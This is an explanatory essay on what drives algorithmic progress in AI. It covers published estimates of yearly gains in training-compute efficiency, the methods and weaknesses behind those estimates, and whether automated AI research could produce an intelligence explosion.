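# What drives algorithmic progress in AI, and whether it could become an intelligence explosion

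## What algorithmic progress and an intelligence explosion are

Algorithmic progress is improvement in AI software, including training data, that gives more capability from the same amount of computation. Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind it, but AI systems now do a growing share. The AI company Anthropic estimates that its own systems completed 26% of its research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, a figure that Chan, Winter and colleagues cite in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). An intelligence explosion would be a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do even better research, and the cycle speeds up until years of AI progress happen in months. Whether this can happen depends on several separate claims, some with good evidence and some with very little.

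### How developers make a language model

Most of the debate concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures the error in these predictions. If the network gave the actual next token probability p, the loss is −ln p, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.3 for one tenth, and zero for certainty. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens.

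The resulting model can continue a text, but it needs post-training to become a useful assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and reward the responses that human raters prefer. More recently, they have also had it attempt mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check, reinforcing the attempts that succeed. They may also build scaffolding, which is ordinary software that lets the finished model use tools or work through a long task in steps.

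Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Running the trained model, called inference, takes further computation.

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to training runs of different sizes to predict the loss of a larger one. In its simplest form, the loss is L₀ + kC⁻ᵃ, where C is training compute, k and a are constants, and L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. If a = 0.15, ten times the compute removes about 29% of the loss above L₀, and another tenfold increase removes 29% of what remains. This is why researchers count in multiples and doublings. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues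 (2026) still use the 2022 "Chinchilla" law, which relates loss to compute and data, as the basic model of pretraining. They note that companies have published hardly any such laws for the reinforcement learning in post-training.

Loss on text is only a rough guide to usefulness, so developers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it solves. A single benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 on the ECI and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025.

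METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Time horizons have doubled roughly every three months since 2024. But the tasks used to measure them take a person 16 hours at most. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also cautions that even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work tested, and that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

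### Chips, money and software

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) attributes better models to three sources. Hardware researchers design chips that do more computation per dollar, companies spend more on chips, and software researchers find ways to get more out of the chips a company already has. GPT-3 was a scaled-up GPT-2, so it was mostly a product of extra computation. ChatGPT came from software work, in which OpenAI modified an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold an informative conversation.

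"Software" here covers the network's structure, the training procedure, the methods for obtaining good data, and the prompts and scaffolding around the finished model. Software improvements can let a new system match an old one with less computation or do something new. The boundary is blurry, since a company that halves the cost of training can spend the saving on a larger model, but only the reduction in computation is easy to quantify. The efficiency gain is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year and, among several competing estimates, an efficiency gain of three times a year. Together these would raise effective compute twelve- to fifteenfold a year,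 provided that better methods help small and large training runs alike.

Arguments about an intelligence explosion focus mostly on software because software improvements can be put to use quickly. A company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas a better chip has to wait for factories, which Chan and colleagues say takes years. If software alone could sustain an acceleration, a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop it.

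### The feedback argument

In 1951 Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. In a passage that later writers quote, his 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

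Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, laid the reasoning out in steps: there will be AI at the human level; it will lead to AI more intelligent than any person; and that will lead to AI as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He attached a condition to each step, that no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention gets in the way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, restated the matter as one of "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", which shifts attention from whether a machine can improve its successor to how much improvement each round returns. The version now under debate is narrower than Good's, since it concerns AI research in particular and does not need a machine that surpasses people at everything:

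1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. More research yields better AI software.
3. Better software yields more AI researchers, or better ones.
4. The resulting gain in research effort outruns the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

If all four hold, software progress speeds up with no additional people or chips.

Premise 1 is already partly true. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, although OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. They support premise 2 by considering the reverse case, arguing that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers.

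They support premise 3 with a calculation. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million full-time researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than today's, which might be badly wrong, but even the low estimate of two million is far more than the few thousand researchers the leading companies employ. Halving the computation each AI researcher needs would double the number.

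Good's "unquestionably" is too strong for premise 4. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that intelligence has grown more slowly than the resources used to increase it. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

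How much this proves depends on the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so, as Ord observes, a steady rise in rating is also exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. There is no agreed scale for intelligence that would settle which description to use. Many recent models of the feedback loop avoid this problem by measuring efficiency instead. If software needs half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. In Ord's view, these models therefore describe a "labour explosion" and leave out the growth of intelligence itself.

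### Three shapes of growth

Suppose AI software doubles in efficiency over the next twelve months. Premise 4 depends on how long the following doublings take. The table shows three cases, in which each doubling takes a third longer than the last, the same time, or a quarter less time.

| Doubling | Fizzling out (months) | Steady exponential (months) | Accelerating (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
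| 2nd | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| 3rd | 21.3 | 12 | 6.8 |
| 4th | 28.4 | 12 | 5.1 |
| 5th | 37.9 | 12 | 3.8 |
| All five | 116 | 60 | 37 |

After four years, the software is not quite eight times as efficient as at the start in the fizzling case, and 16 times as efficient in the steady case. In the accelerating case, the doubling times of 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on add up to exactly 48 months, so infinitely many doublings would be finished by then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. The series is a reasonable model for a while, until hardware, data or the software itself limits progress. For a fully automated field, Chan and colleagues estimate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, close to the 75% in the accelerating case, but their inputs are uncertain enough that progress could also fizzle out.

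Steady exponential growth is already fast. People often call it accelerating because each year adds more than the year before, but the growth rate stays the same. AI has improved in roughly this way for years, with ever more researchers and chips devoted to it.

### Four claims that people confuse

The weakest claim, that AI contributes to AI research at all, is true and unremarkable. Engineers have long used better chips to run better chip-design tools, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that most technologies contribute to their own improvement in a similar way.

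Full automation of research is a much stronger claim. It means AI systems can make technical advances at least equal to those of human researchers, at no greater cost. A company with such systems might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption.

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate keeps rising while people, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. Human researchers can remain part of the process, as long as it does not need more and more of them. The acceleration does not have to last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one component until that component reaches its limit. For example, if the low-level code that runs a network's arithmetic is at 50% of its possible efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency.

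An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration large enough to compress years of AI progress into months. Chan and colleagues use the term in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Their definition would exclude growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. Such growth would transform the field within a couple of years, but Ord shows that it stays finite at every date. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines an explosion much more broadly, as a process "resulting in exponential growth". Taken literally, that would include the steady column of the table.

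Good's argument moves directly from automation to an explosion, but automation may not lead to one. Suppose a company automates all of its research, which multiplies its research effort by ten and makes progress jump. If each doubling of software efficiency then doubles the AI workforce, but the next doubling requires three times as much research as the last, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. The company ends up in the fizzling column even though its research is fully automated. Automated researchers may also have to wait for data, for computing power to run their experiments, or for a training run to finish. Chan and colleagues note that a large run can take three months or more. These obstacles don't rule out an explosion, but they mean that automation alone doesn't establish premise 4.

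Writers use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for all of these claims, which makes them harder to keep apart. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the phrase to Yudkowsky, who meant self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve further. According to a research note from METR, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy use it for any feedback from models to better models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it for fully autonomous improvement, and the researcher Nathan Lambert uses it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Ord deliberately includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon peter out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also includes AI that merely helps with its own development, and treats an explosive outcome as a possibility, particularly under full autonomy.

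Cunningham and colleagues no longer use the phrase as a technical term and instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Their question is better, partly because it prevents a common misreading of the evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a larger role for AI in research does not by itself demonstrate sustained improvement. Anthropic's 26% measures automation and would be compatible with any of the three columns in the table.

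## Measuring progress by the compute needed for the same performance

The second premise of the feedback argument, that more research yields better AI software, is hard to test without a way to measure "better". Benchmark scores are a poor measure because it is unclear whether a rise from 40% to 50% is as large an improvement as a rise from 80% to 90%. Most researchers instead measure how much less training compute is needed to reach the same performance. Their central estimates mostly imply that this compute falls by a factor of 3 to 20 each year, but the uncertainty ranges run from almost no reduction to a several-hundredfold one.

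### A curve that shifts left

Progress can be shown on a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale, and capability on the vertical axis. If a company trains models of many sizes with one fixed recipe of algorithms and data, their results form a rising curve. A better recipe reaches each level of capability with less compute, so its curve lies further to the left.

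Let F_old(c) be the training compute with which the old recipe reaches capability c, and F_new(c) the compute with which the new one does. The efficiency gain is then

G = F_old(c) / F_new(c),

and a run that spends F operations on the new recipe has an effective compute of G × F. Suppose the old recipe needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level and the new one needs 2 × 10²³. The gain is 5. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new recipe has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴, which means it should match what the old recipe would achieve with five times the budget.

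The horizontal distance between the two curves is the logarithm of G, and the vertical distance is the extra capability that the new recipe gives for the same compute. If capability C rises linearly with the logarithm of compute F, so that C = k ln F + b, then a gain of G raises capability at fixed compute by k ln G. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds such a capability scale from 38 benchmarks and estimates k at about 0.168. The ECI is a rescaled version of this scale. A sixfold gain therefore adds about 0.3 points on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 points apart.

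This assumes the curves are parallel. If the new curve is also steeper, the gain depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a gain of about 7.9 times for very small runs and a far larger gain for runs near the frontier.

### GPT-3 and GPT-2 as yardsticks

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, in 2025. In a February 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that the two took about the same compute to train, yet gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. To convert this difference in score into a difference in compute, Ho uses the curve that relates pretraining compute to MMLU score among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. Ho finds the compute at which the curve reaches gpt-oss-20b's score, then divides it by the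 compute gpt-oss-20b actually took. Spread over the years between the two models, this ratio implies that the compute needed for the same score fell by a factor of about 2 to 5 each year.

Over five years, 2 times a year compounds to about 30-fold and 5 times a year to about 3,000-fold, a hundredfold difference. Later GPT models on the curve had better software as well as more compute, which makes compute look more effective than it was and lowers the estimate. The estimate is also pushed up because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, so some of its advantage comes from extra computation each time it is used.

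*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which is sceptical of claims that training efficiency improves exponentially, uses GPT-2, from 2019, as a check, because a modern training program called nanochat matches its performance for far less money. Suppose the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The yearly factor would be the seventh root of 700, or about 2.5, whereas a rate of 10 times a year would have produced a ten-million-fold fall. Faster chips also reduce training time, so the software gain would be smaller than 2.5 times a year unless both runs used the same hardware.

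### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run

A model that takes less compute to train does not always take less compute to run. For example, halving a model's parameters and tripling its training text raises the training compute by 50%, but roughly halves the compute needed for each token the model produces. A company that expects heavy use may prefer this trade, even though it looks like a step backwards by the definition above.

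*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that, for frontier models, the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. That decline reflects better chips and market forces as well as better software, so its similarity to some of the estimates for training doesn't confirm them.

The distinction between training a model and running it matters for the feedback argument, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on running costs, while nearly all the published rates of algorithmic progress concern training. Ho says in a footnote that the two are separate. Treating a figure of 3 or 10 times a year as growth in the AI workforce requires separate evidence about running costs.

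### Following the cheapest model

The most direct way to estimate the efficiency gain is to follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level:

1. Choose a level of capability, such as a score of 30 on some index.
2. List the models that reach it, with their release dates and training compute.
3. Go through the list by date and keep each model that took less training compute than every earlier one.
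4. Plot the logarithm of compute against date for the models that remain, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly fall.
5. Repeat for other levels, and combine the slopes.

Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with the company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At an index score of 30, for example, 31 models qualify, and five of them set a new low for compute between December 2024 and September 2025. The line through those five shows the compute needed falling by 1.22 powers of ten a year, a factor of about 17.

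The median of Scher's twelve such lines is a fall of 16 times a year. He also gave each level a subjective weight and averaged the slopes, which produced the 60 in the title. That higher figure depends heavily on the line for an index score of 45. Its six models, released within seven months, imply that the compute needed falls about 30,000 times a year, although the line drops only about 300-fold in the period it covers. Without that level, the average using Scher's own weights is about 25 times a year. The median hardly changes, so 16 is the better summary of his data.

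Ho, Denain and colleagues tried the same method as a check on their main result, using bands 0.3 points wide on their capability scale. The estimated reduction in compute ranged from 2 to 400 times a year across the bands, with a median of about 10. They consider this method less reliable than their main one and put it in an appendix.

### Fitting capability to compute and date

Estimates of progress in image recognition already depended on the performance level chosen. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that training a model to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012. But as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) recounts, Erdil and Besiroglu later showed that the time it took for the required compute to halve could differ tenfold between performance thresholds. They instead fitted a statistical model to all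 the data, which in effect averages over thresholds. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they found that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, carried the approach over to text. They started from the Chinchilla law,

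L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. They then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the publication date Y even when the real ones stay the same:

N_eff = N e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D e^(d(Y − Y₀)).

Here n and d are the yearly rates at which newer methods make better use of parameters and data, and Y₀ is a reference year. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate n + d, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(n + d) years. Fitting this to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3. The estimate covers only pretraining and its data end before reasoning models existed,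 so it is now best treated as a historical estimate.

For more recent models, Ho, Denain and colleagues use the equation C = k ln F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the software. They first estimate k within single families of models, such as Meta's LLaMA 2, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe, so that only compute can explain differences in their performance. The average k across three LLaMA families is 0.168. They then use this value to compute b for each model at the frontier of capability, and find that b has risen by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

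The estimate depends heavily on k, which is uncertain. The original LLaMA and LLaMA 2 families imply gains of 5 and 4 times a year, but the LLaMA 3.1 family has a flatter slope, which attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to software, and implies 20. The paper doesn't explain why LLaMA 3.1 differs. Estimating k from every model at once, ignoring dates, raises it to 0.22 and lowers the gain to about 3 times a year. Fitting compute and date together in a regression gives a gain of 20 times a year. Small changes of method on a single capability scale can thus reproduce most of the range in the literature.

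Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use METR's time horizon as the measure of capability. They write its growth rate as

growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency),

where ε is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, the percentage by which it lengthens when compute rises by 1%. From the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families they estimate ε at about 0.45, so that ten times the compute makes the horizon almost three times as long. The other two growth rates come from data on released models. Solving for software efficiency gives a continuous growth rate of 1.265 a year, and e^1.265 is about 3.5. Their 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times a year. This estimate has the advantage of including at least some post-training, but only two families determine ε, and in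 both the time horizon levels off somewhat among the largest models.

### The published rates

| Source | Coverage | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | About 3 | 1.8–6.3 as published; 1.5–64 with updated data (both 95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | Slope from model families | 6 | 1–50 across families |
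| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | Cheapest model at each level | 10 | 2–400 across levels |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
| MIRI (Scher), 2025 | Mostly pretraining, 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at each level | 16 (median) | 2–200 (80%), around Scher's overall expectation of 20 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | Time horizon and compute | 3.5 | 2–37 (95%) |
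| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training compute | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

A 95% confidence interval allows for noise in the data if the statistical model is right, while the 80% ranges from Scher and Ho also reflect doubts about the models themselves. Ho is not confident in any single number, but he argues that several approaches all suggest a several-fold improvement each year and that this agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

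The approaches are less independent than they look. Each of the 2025 estimates uses Epoch AI's figures for training compute, and in two of them, part of the slope comes from Llama 3.1. An error in either would affect several rows of the table together. The evidence supports a rate of several times a year fairly well, but it is not precise enough to show whether the rate is 3 or 10 times a year.

If training compute grows about 4.5 times a year, software accounts for roughly 40% of the growth in effective compute, counted in doublings, when efficiency improves 3 times a year, and 60% when it improves 10 times a year. Ho himself finds the higher rate hard to reconcile with the visible changes in model design. At that rate, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, although the two networks have much in common.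 He suspects that better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of the difference.

### Weak data

AI companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. Epoch AI can estimate it for some models, but many of the most important ones are missing from the data, which can change the slope of a trend line. Scher's lines leave out OpenAI's o1 because it has no compute estimate. It would have been the first model in the data at the level of xAI's Grok 3, and it plausibly took less compute. If o1 had been included, Grok 3 would not have counted as the model that reached that level with the least compute, and the line would have started lower and fallen less steeply.

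With so few models, comparing a single pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. But xAI may have used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI did, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about progress over time.

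A commenter on Scher's post suspected that his result depended on models of this sort, particularly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher reran the analysis without those two, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the objection. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored about 66 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. The commenter predicted that within a year some model would score 65 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 13 times less, and Scher also thought this quite likely. The commenter's 80% range began at about a fourfold fall, so a fall of only two- or threefold would have counted against them both.

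Companies also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. If newer models score higher partly because developers trained them on similar questions, an older and larger model can look worse when it is still as useful in practice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some indirect evidence. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures, which concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies have focused their efforts and computers can check the answers. The fourth, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2 that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which might be too little to reveal one. Ho thinks benchmark tuning should lower the estimates only slightly, since models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

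### Laboratories with different software

A more serious objection applies to statistical models such as Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, which treats software quality as a function of the date alone, as though every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can bias the estimate when laboratories choose their compute partly based on how good their algorithms are.

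Suppose that in a given year laboratory A has software ten times as efficient as laboratory B's and also trains with ten times the compute. A's model performs as if it had a hundred times B's compute. An analyst who sees only the tenfold difference in real compute overestimates how much compute improves performance. The analyst then attributes too much of the progress across years to growing compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. Now suppose that A has the same software advantage but uses a tenth of B's compute, so the two models perform equally well. Compute appears to make no difference, so the analyst attributes all the progress to the passage of time and overestimates algorithmic progress.

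Whitfill's own summary, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, reports a simulation in which the bias reached a factor of four in either direction. He also applied some experimental results and found weak evidence that the 2024 estimate overstates progress by a factor of nine, though he calls this step speculative. If the factor applies to the continuous growth rate, the estimate falls from 3 times a year to about 1.13 times. Ho, whose paper Whitfill criticizes, concedes that the objection may be devastating.

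The later estimates, by Ho, Denain and colleagues and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, take their main slope from single model families. Every model in a family has the same software, so differences in software cannot distort the measured effect of compute. But the slope then depends on two or three families of openly released models, and nobody knows whether it also holds for the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A company could answer Whitfill's objection more convincingly by training models of several sizes with a recipe from 2020 and again with a current one, which would measure the gain directly. At the scale of today's leading models, that experiment would be very expensive.

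### Catching up and moving the frontier

Even with perfect data, tracking which model reaches a capability with the least training compute would measure only what Scher calls catch-up, which is how quickly others can match a capability using less compute than the first developer. This is the right measure for predicting how soon smaller companies could develop a dangerous capability. An intelligence explosion depends instead on progress at the frontier, meaning how much software improvements would improve the best models if training compute stayed the same.

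Catch-up may well be faster. A developer catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a more capable one. As Ho points out, this moves the left-hand part of the curve without allowing anyone to reach a higher capability than before with the same budget. The developer also knows that the goal is achievable, and may know roughly how someone else achieved it. But Scher notes that if extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier, a software improvement there replaces an enormous amount of compute, and the efficiency gain could be larger than in catch-up.

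To measure frontier progress directly, researchers would need to know how well older methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them. They can estimate this by training small models with an old recipe and extrapolating. Ho, Denain and colleagues instead took models that had been at the frontier when they appeared and looked for better ones that developers later trained with about the same compute. Capability at fixed compute rose by a median of about 0.4 points a year, with results from 0.1 to 1.6 depending on the compute budget. At their average slope, 0.4 points corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 11 times a year. However, the later models may have learned from larger ones, so this still isn't a clean measure of frontier progress.

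The distinction between catch-up and frontier progress may explain part of the spread in the table. Scher explicitly presents 16 as a catch-up figure. The estimate of 6 is closer to the frontier because it comes from the most capable models of their time and excludes models known to have learned from larger ones. The lower figure is therefore the safer starting point for judging whether an intelligence explosion could happen. Anyone who uses 16 or 60 has to argue that frontier progress is as fast as catch-up progress.

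### Post-training and reasoning models

Post-training is the hardest part to measure. The 2024 estimate excludes it, and the later ones capture it only in part, because companies publish very little about how much compute it takes. Ho also lists Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold gain per year from post-training, which has no supporting argument, and an estimate by Davidson and colleagues that individual techniques usually give a gain of 5 to 30 times.

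Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, are the best-studied case. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimate how many times as much pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to perform as well. They call this the compute-equivalent gain. They first fit an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores within one company's models. Then they pair a reasoning model with the ordinary model the company probably built it from, find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divide that by the ordinary model's compute.

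On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about ninefold. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning versions took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones, so at first sight a tenfold gain took little extra training compute.

Much of the compute is used after training, when people run the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let Ho and Berg separate the effects of the new training and of longer thinking. The two contribute about equally on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold total gain would be the product of a gain of about 3.2 times from each. With extended thinking, the model writes 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Even without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many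 as its predecessor, so some of the gain credited to training also comes from longer answers. A measure that counts only training compute includes the benefit of this extra text but omits the compute used to generate it. That compute would matter in an automated research department, since each AI researcher would occupy more of the company's chips.

The estimate has other weaknesses. Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on. Their curve also includes software improvements from one ordinary model to the next, so it overstates the effect of pretraining compute and probably leads them to underestimate the gain. Finally, a tenfold gain from a new technique is a single jump, which becomes an annual rate only if developers keep finding techniques of similar value or keep improving this one.

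The size of the jump also varies with the task. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks they examined. Progress was slight in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken, but very large in competition mathematics. No single efficiency gain describes all of these tasks, and an average depends on which benchmarks researchers have built, most of which have answers that are easy to check.

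Some improvements are hard to measure as savings in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts training on human preferences, reinforcement learning on checkable problems and the ability to handle images in a separate class, as changes that efficiency does not really capture. A small model with such training often matches a larger one without it, and one can count that gain as compute saved if the larger model could exist. But Ho and Berg acknowledge that when the gain is very large, the equivalent pretraining run may be impossible, because there is not enough text in the world for it.

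## Innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run

The published rates show how fast the compute needed for a given performance has fallen, but not why. There seem to be too few new ideas to account for the whole fall. One explanation is that a handful of innovations help large training runs far more than small ones. Part of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries would then be the growing benefit of a few old ones as companies train larger models, and progress would slow if training compute stopped growing.

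### A shift or a change of slope

A scaling law is a straight line when the part of the loss that more compute can still remove is plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes. A scale-independent innovation moves the line to the left without changing its slope, so its efficiency gain is the same for a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP as for one of 10²⁵. The gain from a scale-dependent innovation grows with the size of the run, usually because the new line is steeper.

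Suppose the removable loss is proportional to C⁻ᵃ under the old recipe and to C⁻ᵇ under the new one, where C is training compute. Setting the two losses equal shows that the efficiency gain for a run of size C on the new recipe is proportional to C^(b/a − 1). If a and b are equal, the gain is constant. If b is 40% larger than a, the gain grows as C^0.4, so it rises about 2.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

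### Removing one innovation at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to break down a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, a figure from Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. They began with ablations, which remove one innovation at a time. They trained a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models), replaced one modern component with an older one, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%, so these models are very weak.

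| Modern component | Older component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Rescaling signals before each layer's computation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD | 1.87 |
| Newer schedules for the size of those adjustments | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

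Multiplying such gains overstates their joint effect. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer with four older components at once. Multiplying the separately measured gains implied that the modern version would be 3.43 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The old components suited one another, so putting just one of them into a modern model reduces efficiency by more than the newer component originally improved it. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. They also found that papers proposing an innovation report larger gains than later papers that test it.

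Estimates for some innovations came from other studies because they are hard to test in such small networks. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, seemed to give a gain of about 2 at most. A poor method of cutting text into tokens can raise the cost of training by 68%. The ablations and the other studies each account for a factor of less than 10, so together they explain a factor of less than 100 and leave a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

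### LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was the leading design for text before the Transformer arrived in 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read. A Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs on the same web text at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and about 20 million for the LSTM. They tuned the size of the training steps separately for each design, subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9, and fitted a line to the best results at each level of compute. The slope was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute removes about 19% of the Transformer's loss above that minimum and 14% of the LSTM's.

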